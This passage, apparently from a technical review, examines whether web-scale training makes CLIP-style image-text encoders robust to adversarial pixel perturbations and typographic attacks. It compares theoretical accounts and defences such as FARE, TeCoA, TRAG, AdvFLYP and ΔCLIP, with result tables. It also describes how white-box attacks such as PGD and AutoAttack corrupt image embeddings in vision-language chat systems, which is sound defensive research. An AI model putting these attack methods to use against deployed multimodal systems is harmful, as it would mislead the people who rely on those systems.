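The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues quantifies the third premise. The dog photograph's cosine with the "dog" prompt exceeds its cosine with the "cat" prompt by 0.06. Suppose that this gap responds linearly to each of the picture's 150,528 pixel values, with a gradient of the same magnitude everywhere. If an attacker changes every value by 1/255 in the harmful direction, a gradient of about 0.0001 per value is enough to close the gap. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this gradient means that taking one value from black to full brightness would move the gap by 0.0001.) Changes of the same size with random signs typically move the gap by only about 0.00015, which is smaller by a factor of 388, the square root of 150,528. At 1/255, a random pattern closes the gap only if all its signs are right, which has a probability of 1 in 2 to the power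 150,528. With a budget of 4/255, only 62.5% of the signs have to be right, but random signs still achieve this less than once in 10²⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

Assuming equal gradients makes the ratio as large as possible. If the gradient's values follow a normal distribution, the ratio falls to about 310. If only 1% of the pixel values matter, it is still 39. The assumption of linearity is harder to defend because a deep network's gradient changes with the image, but Xing and colleagues' experiments on CLIP showed the same contrast between random noise and optimised changes.

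Real variation is often more uniform than random signs. Brighter light, for example, raises nearly every pixel value at once, but the effects on the score still mostly cancel if about half the gradient's signs are positive and half negative. Natural changes do move the score when they alter something the model uses, such as the shape of an ear, but they usually change many pixel values by far more than one step.

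The training set has enough images to cover all the directions, with about 2,700 for every pixel value in a picture. In a linear model, that many images would determine the weight on every direction in which the images vary at all. Robustness depends on how much natural images vary in the harmful directions and whether that variation correlates with the caption.

### How little the loss rewards insensitivity

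The same photograph gives a rough measure of the pressure in the fourth premise. With only the two captions to choose from, CLIP's loss on it is

$$L = \log\left(1+e^{-100\Delta}\right)$$

where Δ is the gap between the cosines. At Δ = 0.06, the loss is 0.0025. Now suppose that every training picture came with random noise of one step per pixel value. The gap would move up or down by about 0.00015, and the average loss would rise by about 0.0000003, or one part in 8,000. Training could gain no more than this by making the model ignore the noise.

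An attacker with the same one-step budget who closes the gap raises the loss to 0.69, which is 280 times its original value. Such attacked pictures would create strong training pressure, but they are almost absent from the training average. Noise matters more when a picture's two captions are tied, but even then it adds a negligible 0.00003 or so to the loss.

Even a tiny pressure might add up over billions of training examples if nothing opposed it.

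### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that something does oppose it, because a classifier gains accuracy from some of the patterns that attackers exploit. They define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

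$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0$$

and robustly useful if it stays that way when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. The ordinary loss does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because it depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

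To test whether non-robust features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified pictures with correct labels.

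| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet in nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% or 11%, so the perturbations contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary pictures. Some of the accuracy might instead come from faint traces of the target's visible features in the perturbations, and a reply by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind with random targets. The last row is less open to this objection. If every ship there carried the label "frog", for example, a network that learned from visible shapes would label real ships as frogs and score badly.

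A classifier with only two features shows why more data need not help. Let the first feature average +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and let the second average +0.02 or −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The second feature is tiny but very reliable. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives

$$s(x) = x_1 + 800\,x_2$$

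This classifier is right 99.998% of the time, but only 4% of the time if an attacker can change each feature by 0.03. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 84% of the time, and 83% under the same attack. Unlimited data would not change the ordinary classifier, because 800 is the correct weight for its purpose.

This account requires changing the third premise. Natural images do vary in the harmful directions, but that variation correlates with the class. They almost never contain the small, reliable pattern for "frog" when everything visible shows a ship. This account also strengthens the fourth premise, since the loss can reward sensitivity to the directions an attacker uses.

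Training on web data should eliminate patterns that predict the label only within ImageNet, perhaps because of how its pictures were collected, but keep those that predict captions across the whole web. More data would only help the model estimate their weights more precisely.

It is unclear whether this describes CLIP, because Ilyas and colleagues studied supervised networks with a handful of classes. They also expect separately trained networks to learn similar non-robust features, so that perturbations made for one network also fool another. In their tests, the architectures that learned best from a ResNet-50's perturbed images were also fooled most often by perturbations made for that ResNet-50. CLIP-style encoders fit this pattern only in part. *Adversarial Illusions* reports that targeted perturbations almost never transferred between a ResNet and a vision transformer, which suggests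 that many of the exploited patterns depend on the architecture as well as the data.

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite a reply by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing useful for a new network to learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise because networks store more features than they have neurons, a problem that broader data would not obviously fix either.

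### How much data robust learning needs

Another possibility is that CLIP's training set is large enough for ordinary accuracy but too small for robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require far more data than ordinary accuracy. Their main model has two classes, each a cloud of points in d dimensions. The clouds are centred at θ and −θ, each about √d from the origin, and have the same random spread σ in every direction.

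With σ around d to the power ¼, a single labelled point is enough to build a classifier with an error of at most 1%. Withstanding an ℓ∞ budget of ε takes a number of points N that satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\ \le\ N\ \le\ C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where c and C are constants. Below the lower limit, every learning algorithm does hardly better than guessing under attack, however clever it is and however much computing power it has. For a budget of fixed size, the extra data grows roughly as √d, which is again 388 for one of CLIP's pictures. Multiplying OpenAI's 400 million pairs by 388 gives 155 billion, but this is only an illustration. The constants are unknown, images are not two round clouds, and the model's ε is relative to the distance between the classes, so it doesn't convert into steps of a pixel value. For very small budgets, the theorem requires no extra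 data at all.

The extra requirement also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two can be trained on a single point and withstand any attack that changes each coordinate by less than 1. Adding such a rounding step to a network improved its robustness on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

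Experiments with real images also suggest that robustness needs more data. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, a network classified its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. These networks were all trained on adversarial perturbations, so the experiments show that adversarial training works better with more data, but not what more data does for a model like CLIP, whose training includes no such perturbations.

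### Adversarial examples as ordinary errors

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) disputes that adversarial examples need a special explanation. Image classifiers make some mistakes on pictures with added random noise. Ford and colleagues argue that in a space with many dimensions, even a low rate of such mistakes means that some misclassified picture lies very close to the original.

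For a linear classifier the relation is exact. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error at rate μ, the straight-line distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The typical noisy picture is much further away, at σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image and 38.8 for a picture of CLIP's input size. The nearest error is thus about 24 times closer than the noise for the small image and 167 times closer for the large one.

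Ford and colleagues estimated both quantities for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and most of the test images lay close to the linear prediction. They also used a geometric theorem to show that, for a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy picture as far from an error as possible. Any classifier that makes errors in noise at a given rate must therefore have errors near most noisy pictures. The theorem does not cover the clean picture, where the link between error rate and distance rests on the measurements.

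On this view, web data should help to the extent that it reduces errors under noise, but even a large reduction helps little. At the same σ, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Web data also has not made CLIP unusually tolerant of artificial corruptions. In RoZ, CLIP lost about as much accuracy to them as a supervised model of the same design.

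The formula also explains why Xing and colleagues could add faint noise to CLIP's pictures without any loss. Gaussian noise of similar strength has a σ of about 0.009. Even if such noise caused only one error in a million on a linear model, the nearest error would be just 0.043 away from the original picture. Changing every value of a picture by 1/255 moves it 1.52, about 35 times that distance. Thousands of trials with random noise could therefore produce no errors in a model that an attacker can defeat with a small fraction of that change.

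Ilyas and colleagues object that this account doesn't explain the errors under noise. The objection is fair, but the two views are compatible, because a classifier that relies on tiny, reliable patterns will make mistakes when noise hides them. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy pictures moderately improved robustness to attack, but their results also show how narrow such gains can be. An ImageNet network trained with noise got 57% of very noisy pictures right, but only 10% after JPEG compression had altered them in ways that are hard to see. Nobody had optimised those changes to cause errors, so some small changes can be harmful even without an attacker, at least in pictures that are already badly degraded.

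### Larger and newer models without a defence

If the argument is right, the accuracy of larger and better image-text models will stay near zero under white-box attack if their developers do nothing to defend against it. RoZ includes six of OpenAI's encoders, and Wang and colleagues report the size of the smallest perturbation that DeepFool found for the median image. The table converts this size into steps of 1/255.

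| CLIP encoder | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Accuracy under BIM at 8/255 | Median perturbation, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.0% | 0% | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 72.6% | 0% | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 79.2% | 0% | 0.13 |
| ViT-B/32 | 69.3% | 0% | 0.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.8% | 0% | 0.23 |

The largest ResNet beats the smallest by 19 points on renditions, and the median perturbation needed to fool it is about two and a half times as large. The larger model is therefore somewhat more robust to attack, but some of the gain probably reflects its higher accuracy on unaltered images, and even 0.13 of a step is tiny. All six encoders learned from the same 400 million pairs, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of more data.

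Some of the evidence on newer models comes from chat systems. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) used APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack, to test systems built on CLIP and on SigLIP at two image resolutions. Accuracy fell sharply at both resolutions on every task but one. Using a larger language model, up to 13 billion parameters, did not help either, presumably because the attack had already corrupted the image embedding.

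*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested models on ImageNet using two attacks from AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 2/255, and also tested them with attacks on text. Only models whose image and text encoders were both adversarially trained withstood both kinds of attack. The same defence worked on ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, which are larger encoders than ViT-L/14.

A more hopeful result comes from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which relates the success rate of attacks, in per cent, to the number x of training images:

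$$\text{success rate} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(x)$$

Training on ten times as many images lowers the attack success rate by about three percentage points. For 400 million images the formula gives 28%, and halving that would take about 30,000 times as many, or 12 trillion. This slope may overstate the benefit of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59). CLIP models followed the trend poorly. The largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on images without captions, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. SigLIP 2 came close, but with about 155 times as much training data.

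These attacks are almost certainly weaker than the white-box search at 2/255 that reduces CLIP's accuracy to zero, because an undefended network resists 90% of them. The trend is better read as evidence about milder disturbances, where, by this argument, data can help.

SigLIP 2 also did best on nearly all the image sets in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit that uses the term "natural adversarial". Those sets include ImageNet-A and RTA-100 (the photographs with handwritten words). Neither set was computed from SigLIP 2's gradients, so a model can score well on them and still have zero robust accuracy. Attacking SigLIP 2's image encoder at 1/255 or 2/255, with full access to its weights, would test its robustness directly.

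### Do the two kinds of robustness rise together?

If robustness to natural distribution shift led to adversarial robustness, or the reverse, models with more of one should tend to have more of the other. Taori and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet models in their collection that had either a robustness method or extra training data. The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and effective robustness under PGD attacks, which included ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255, was practically zero (−0.05). The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on image corruptions such as blur and noise was 0.24.

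ImageNetV2 is a mild shift, and results differed on some other sets. Adversarially trained models had positive effective robustness on the video sets, averaging 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid and 4.9 on Youtube-BB. This is probably because these sets score a model by its worst result across similar frames, which is the natural test closest to an attack. But among the ResNet-50s, adversarially trained models were less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary models were, by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid and 0.7 on Youtube-BB.

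The clearest exception is ImageNet-R, where one model trained against PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than without the defence. Becoming insensitive to small pixel patterns may well help with paintings and sculptures, where those patterns differ from the ones in photographs. The argument here is about whether training on natural data makes a model resist attacks, not the reverse, so this result doesn't contradict it.

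The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) gives a reason for the uneven pattern. Greater distance from the nearest error provably improves robustness to random noise, because both involve small changes in pixel values. Pixel distance is a poor measure of natural shifts. A photograph and a sketch of the same dog are very far apart in pixel values, so a guarantee about small distances doesn't cover the sketch.

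Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models, as a group, did better than their supervised counterparts on natural shifts but averaged 11.8% below them on synthetic shifts and attacks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* reports that a version of CLIP built to withstand attacks was less accurate than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A and RTA-100.

### Written words are in the data

Typographic attacks succeed for a different reason. Text is common in web images and tends to match the caption, so natural variation does include changes in text like those an attacker makes, and training encourages the model to respond to them.

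A word written in an image fits Ilyas and colleagues' description of a useful feature that an attacker can turn against the label, except that people can see it. On RoZ's typographic test sets, where the word names a wrong class, the CLIP models' performance falls by 34.7% on average.

More web data of the same kind should therefore make the attack work better, at least until a model reads well. The SCAM results fit this, since handwritten notes misled the ViT-B/32 models only after long training. But the right data could plausibly weaken the attack. Developers could pair pictures of an apple bearing an "iPod" note with captions that describe an apple, and the loss would penalise a model for matching the picture to the word. Such pictures are easy to make without access to any model, and training on a sample of words, objects and lettering may protect reasonably well against others. A collection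 of pixel perturbations doesn't generalise in this way, because each new network has its own gradients.

### Could enough data, or the right data, still work?

The strongest case for data comes from the same theoretical work. In Schmidt and colleagues' main model, ordinary learning produces a robust classifier without adversarial training if the data set is large enough. The method multiplies the points of the negative class by −1, averages all the labelled points, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier is accurate even with few points, but it is easy to attack until it has enough of them.

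The two-feature example leads to the opposite conclusion, since unlimited data leaves that classifier at 4% under attack. The results differ because Schmidt and colleagues' clouds are equally wide in all directions, while the second feature in the example varies 200 times less than the first. In a similar model with normally distributed data, Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a given total variance, the extra loss from an attack is smallest when the variance is equal in every direction. Photographs vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The setting where more data is enough therefore looks less realistic than the two-feature example.

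Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated that the right data can make a network more robust to attack. They first trained a network to resist attacks. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they then took an unrelated picture and altered it until its internal features in the robust network matched those of the CIFAR-10 picture. They gave the altered picture the CIFAR-10 picture's label and trained a new network on these altered pictures in the ordinary way. The perturbation sizes in the table are straight-line (L2) lengths, not limits on the change to each pixel value.

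| Training | No attack | Perturbation of 0.25 | Perturbation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the altered pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The network in the middle row was never trained on adversarial examples, yet its robustness held up when Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps. Ordinary training, which minimizes average loss, can therefore produce some robustness if the training images contain few of the fragile patterns.

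But the altered pictures came from a network that had already trained on worst-case perturbations, and models trained on them gained only part of that network's robustness. The pictures were not collected from the web, and no filter on captions or image quality would select anything like them. The result supports adding information about the worst case to the training data, but it gives no reason to expect the same benefit from a larger sample of ordinary pictures. Developers of CLIP-style models can also add that information directly by training on perturbed web images.

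More web data might still improve adversarial robustness slowly. In RoZ, the median perturbations needed to fool a model grow a little with the size of the encoder, and they might grow with data as well. A fair test could use existing models, because Tu and colleagues used CLIP models trained on LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs. The test would run an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient perturbation on encoders of the same design from each subset, using images that all of them classify correctly. This would show whether the distance to the nearest error grows with the amount of web data, and how quickly.

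## What gives worst-case protection, and its price under natural shift

Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on images perturbed against it, can raise CLIP's robust accuracy above zero. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with a method called FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings). Under attack at a budget of 4/255, their encoder classifies 40.6% of ImageNet-R and 30.9% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, while the original CLIP gets nothing right. Without an attack, accuracy falls from 87.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet-R and from 59.6% to 56.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and the loss is much larger on other test sets. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more robust to attacks but less robust to natural shift.

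### Training against the attacker

Adversarial fine-tuning solves a min-max problem:

$$\phi_{\text{FT}}=\underset{\phi}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\phi,z)$$

For each batch, the inner step keeps the encoder's weights fixed and runs PGD to find the perturbed images z with the highest loss. The outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss on those images. The next batch needs a new attack because perturbations made for the old weights may not work on the new ones. CLIP's original training has only the outer step.

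The method takes far less compute than training CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps per image and went through ImageNet twice, which comes to about 28 million passes through the encoder. The original training processed 12.8 billion images, so the fine-tuning took about 0.2% as many passes.

Methods differ mainly in the loss L. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the cross-entropy over the prompts for ImageNet's classes. With f_k for the cosine between the image and prompt k, Schlarmann and colleagues write it as

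$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{f_y(\phi,z)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(\phi,z)}}$$

This loss depends only on ImageNet's thousand prompts, so training can distort the embedding in directions that matter for other classes, such as car models or types of land use, without any penalty. The loss also ignores the embedding's length. Doubling the length of every embedding would leave the cosines unchanged, but LLaVA's language model would then receive numbers twice as large as those it was trained on.

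FARE uses no labels or text. It pulls the embedding of the perturbed image back to where the original encoder φ_Org put the unperturbed one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

Since the perturbation δ may be zero, a low loss also means that unperturbed images keep nearly their old embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this preserves the cosine with any text t:

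$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}$$

If the embedding moves by less than 1.5% of its length, every cosine changes by less than 0.03. A dog photograph whose "dog" cosine is 0.06 above its "cat" cosine then keeps its label, even if the first falls and the second rises by almost 0.03. The same bound applies between a perturbed image's new embedding and the clean image's old one. In real encoders, embeddings move much further than this, so the theorem explains the design but doesn't certify any labels.

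### Where accuracy falls

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) retested both kinds of encoder on a different random sample of images and added three natural shifts that Schlarmann and colleagues had left out. Their robust accuracies for FARE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are within 0.1 points of the originals. All encoders in the table are ViT-L/14, and both defences trained at 4/255. Taori and colleagues found straight trends between test sets on the scale of the odds of a correct answer, p/(1−p).

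| Test set | CLIP, no attack | FARE, no attack | Fall in odds with FARE | FARE at 4/255 | TeCoA, no attack | TeCoA at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 70.8% | 21% | 35.4% | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 62.2% | 29% | 23.3% | 64.1% | 30.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% | 56.7% | 11% | 30.9% | 54.2% | 34.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 87.8% | 80.2% | 44% | 40.7% | 74.4% | 41.9% |
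| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 43.9% | 65% | 9.7% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8% | 23.7% | 87% | 2.6% | 19.8% | 3.0% |

FARE lowers accuracy only slightly on sketches, but by 25 points on ObjectNet and 47 on ImageNet-A, which contain photographs of real objects in odd positions or otherwise hard to recognise. The odds of a correct answer fall by more on most of the shifted test sets than on ImageNet itself, and ImageNet-Sketch is the only one where they fall by less.

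Accuracy under natural shift can fall even when ImageNet accuracy rises. A TeCoA encoder trained at the smaller budget of 2/255 improves on ImageNet from 75.5% to 80.1%, because it trained on ImageNet's labels, but drops 21 points on ObjectNet and 38 on ImageNet-A.

This pattern may arise because a defended encoder has to ignore faint details that an attacker could fake. That does little harm on drawings, which have strong outlines and little fine texture. It could do more harm on a half-hidden object seen from behind, which may be recognisable only from several weak clues. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it fits the fact that an ImageNet model from Taori and colleagues became more accurate on renditions after training against PGD.

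Schlarmann and colleagues report that FARE and TeCoA are less accurate than the original CLIP on classes outside ImageNet's. On EuroSAT, which has satellite images in ten classes, CLIP scores 62.6% and FARE 18.3%. On Stanford Cars, CLIP scores 77.9%, FARE 63.8% and TeCoA 37.9%. Averaged over 13 datasets other than ImageNet, CLIP scores 73.1%, FARE 61.1% and TeCoA 54.2%.

Under attack at 4/255, the same average is 32.4% for FARE and 31.9% for TeCoA, but that small lead comes from one dataset, PCAM. It has two classes of tissue sample, and FARE scores 50.0% on it without an attack and 50.2% with one. A model that gives nearly every picture the same answer would score like this, and an attack could hardly lower its score. Without PCAM, the averages are practically equal, at 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. FARE's advantage is therefore its higher accuracy on unaltered images.

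### Paying less for the same protection

A larger budget reduces accuracy more. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, trained a separate ViT-B/32 encoder for each budget and attacked it at the same budget. Their own method is TRAG. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets, on which the original CLIP scores 65.6% without an attack.

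| Budget | FARE, no attack | FARE, attacked | TRAG, no attack | TRAG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 61.9% | 38.7% | 63.7% | 44.4% |
| 2/255 | 57.1% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 35.1% |
| 3/255 | 52.5% | 22.8% | 56.4% | 28.1% |
| 4/255 | 47.7% | 17.9% | 54.6% | 22.2% |

With FARE, each extra step of protection lowers accuracy on unaltered images by four to five points. At 4/255, TRAG loses 11 points compared with FARE's 18, and TRAG is also more robust.

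TRAG's gain comes from being selective about which changes to the embedding it penalises. Let Δr be the difference between the perturbed image's new embedding and the clean image's original one, both scaled to length one. FARE, in this simplified form, penalises every direction equally, while TRAG uses a matrix M_x that weights them:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}\approx\Delta r^{\top}\Delta r\qquad\qquad L_{\text{TRAG}}=\Delta r^{\top}M_x\,\Delta r$$

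To find the weights, Cui and colleagues vary the numbers that represent a class name inside the text encoder and record the directions in which the text embedding moves. Small changes of meaning show up in those directions, so movement along them gets a higher penalty. They repeat this for ImageNet's thousand class names and, for each image, give the most influence to the names that fit it best.

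Suppose there were only two directions, with weights of 1.8 and 0.2. TRAG would penalize a movement of 0.1 by 0.018 along the first and 0.002 along the second, whereas FARE would penalize it by 0.01 along either. TRAG therefore lets the encoder move along the second direction with little penalty if that helps it resist attacks.

At 2/255, TRAG's encoder scores 41.4% on unaltered sketches, slightly above the original CLIP's 40.8%, and 22.7% under attack. On ImageNet-R, its accuracy on unaltered images falls from 66.3% to 61.5%, and it scores 34.3% under attack. So an encoder can gain some worst-case protection without losing accuracy on one natural shift. But the method also uses ImageNet's labels, which raise its ImageNet accuracy from 61.9% to 71.2%, so even the sketch result is a decline in effective robustness. Cui and colleagues did not test ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, where the other defences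 lose the most accuracy. Their attacks ran for 20 steps, against 100 in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, so the accuracies under attack may be somewhat too high.

### Web pairs instead of ImageNet labels

Diverse web data gives CLIP its accuracy under natural shift, so it might also reduce the accuracy lost in adversarial fine-tuning. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* with a method called AdvFLYP. They fine-tuned CLIP on a million image-text pairs from LAION's web collection, using CLIP's own contrastive loss both to compute the perturbations and to train against them. Because that loss compares every image with every caption in a batch, the attack optimises all the batch's perturbations jointly. Two extra loss terms keep the perturbed images' embeddings and caption probabilities close to those of the clean images and of the original CLIP.

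The main comparison is with PMG-AFT, from *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024). PMG-AFT adds a penalty to TeCoA that keeps the model's output probabilities near the original CLIP's, and it trains on ImageNet's labels. All encoders are ViT-B/32, and the attack is ten-step PGD at 1/255.

| Test set | CLIP, no attack | PMG-AFT, no attack | AdvFLYP, no attack | PMG-AFT, attacked | AdvFLYP, attacked |
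|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8% | 61.7% | 52.4% | 39.4% | 31.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 65.1% | 59.9% | 60.4% | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.5% | 36.9% | 37.1% | 25.1% | 25.4% |
| ObjectNet | 33.3% | 21.5% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 10.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.7% | 12.3% | 13.3% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Training on web image-text pairs hardly reduces the loss of accuracy under natural shift. Without an attack, PMG-AFT loses an average of 9.2 points across the four shifted sets, and AdvFLYP, which trains on web pairs, loses 8.6. Both lose most on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. AdvFLYP would look much better than PMG-AFT on effective robustness, but mainly because its ImageNet accuracy is nine points lower.

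The adversarial loss seems to cause most of the drop in accuracy, whatever the training images are. Xing and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 images without attacks. Average accuracy on 14 other datasets changed from 62.0% to 60.5% with ImageNet images and to 62.1% with image-text pairs from the web. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered the same average to 54.3% with PMG-AFT and 55.8% with AdvFLYP.

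The AdvFLYP experiments also help separate the effect of the images from that of the text. One experiment kept the ImageNet training images but replaced each label with a description written by a language model that accepts images. The table shows average accuracy over the 14 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Training images | Text | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class labels (PMG-AFT) | 33.9% |
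| ImageNet | Class labels, with a contrastive loss | 33.3% |
| ImageNet | Generated descriptions, with a contrastive loss | 36.9% |
| One million web images | Web captions, with a contrastive loss | 37.7% |

The contrastive loss alone doesn't help. Richer text adds about three points, and switching to web pictures adds less than one. The last two rows also include an extra penalty on the embedding, but adding that penalty to PMG-AFT had no effect. For natural shift, by contrast, Fang and colleagues found that the pictures mattered and the language hardly did. With a label such as "dog", the attack moves the image away from one word, while a description mentions much else that an attacker could target. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) makes a similar argument for using captions in adversarial fine-tuning, and finds that TeCoA overfits to the class prompts and neglects the rest of the image.

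Web pictures gave a small gain on average, but they helped on some datasets and hurt on others. On Stanford Cars, web pairs gave 24.6% and the described ImageNet pictures 19.3%. On the pet breeds of OxfordPets, web pairs gave 59.9% and the ImageNet pictures 65.0%. The best source depends on the test set, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on natural shift.

Training AdvFLYP on more image-text pairs raises its accuracy both with and without an attack. With 100,000 web pairs, it reaches 31.8% under AutoAttack and 53.7% without an attack, and with a million it reaches 37.7% and 55.8%. Web data therefore improves robustness when the training loss includes adversarial examples, although a model trained on it without them has near-zero accuracy under attack.

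Cui and colleagues' tests are less favourable to web data. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 encoders at 2/255 with seven methods, first on ImageNet and then on CC3M, a set of about three million web pairs. Six of the seven methods had lower robust accuracy with CC3M, including TRAG, which scored 35.1% compared with 39.1% on ImageNet training. Three of the 16 test sets share ImageNet's classes, which gives ImageNet training an advantage. With CC3M, AdvFLYP's robust accuracy was 29.0%, below PMG-AFT's 32.5%, whereas the AdvFLYP paper ranked AdvFLYP higher. With a few million pairs, the benefit of web data seems to depend on the method and the test sets.

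### Adversarial training from the start

Wang and colleagues built ΔCLIP, the first part of their double defence, by training against attacks at web scale instead of modifying a model that had already been trained. They first trained a text encoder in the ordinary way and froze it. They then trained the image encoder on DataComp-1B, a web collection, adding perturbations designed to match each picture to the wrong caption.

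ΔCLIP's training began with images of 112 by 112 pixels and only two attack steps, to save computation, and ended with images of 336 by 336 pixels, four attack steps and a budget of 8/255. It processed about 5.8 billion images, while FARE needs 2.6 million, and took roughly a week on a large cluster of Google's processors. The table gives ΔCLIP's results at 4/255 and the share of its clean accuracy that each model keeps under attack.

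| Test set | ΔCLIP, no attack | ΔCLIP at 4/255 | Share ΔCLIP keeps | Share FARE keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.8% | 60.0% | 80% | 50% |
| ImageNetV2 | 66.7% | 49.4% | 74% | 37% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 57.4% | 84% | 54% |
| ImageNet-R | 91.3% | 81.5% | 89% | 51% |
| ObjectNet | 63.3% | 42.9% | 68% | 22% |
| ImageNet-A | 46.1% | 21.6% | 47% | 11% |

These results are far better than any fine-tuned encoder's. ΔCLIP recognises about as many renditions under attack as FARE does without an attack. It also outperforms OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on unaltered renditions and sketches, but does worse on ObjectNet and much worse on ImageNet-A.

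The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. ΔCLIP uses a larger encoder (ViT-H/14), larger images, a larger training budget, an additional captioning loss and a mix of web and machine-written captions. Encoder size alone matters a lot. In Cui and colleagues' tests, FARE's robust accuracy at 2/255 rises from 29.3% with ViT-B/32 to 45.0% with ViT-L/14 on the same training images.

Wang and colleagues claim "little-to-no cost" in accuracy on unaltered images, but they compare ΔCLIP with smaller models trained on other data. A ViT-L/14 trained on LAION without any defence scores 46.5% on ImageNet-A, as low as ΔCLIP, so the training data could explain why ΔCLIP falls short of the 70.8% that OpenAI's model scores. Measuring how adversarial training affects accuracy would require training the same ViT-H/14 on the same image-text pairs without attacks.

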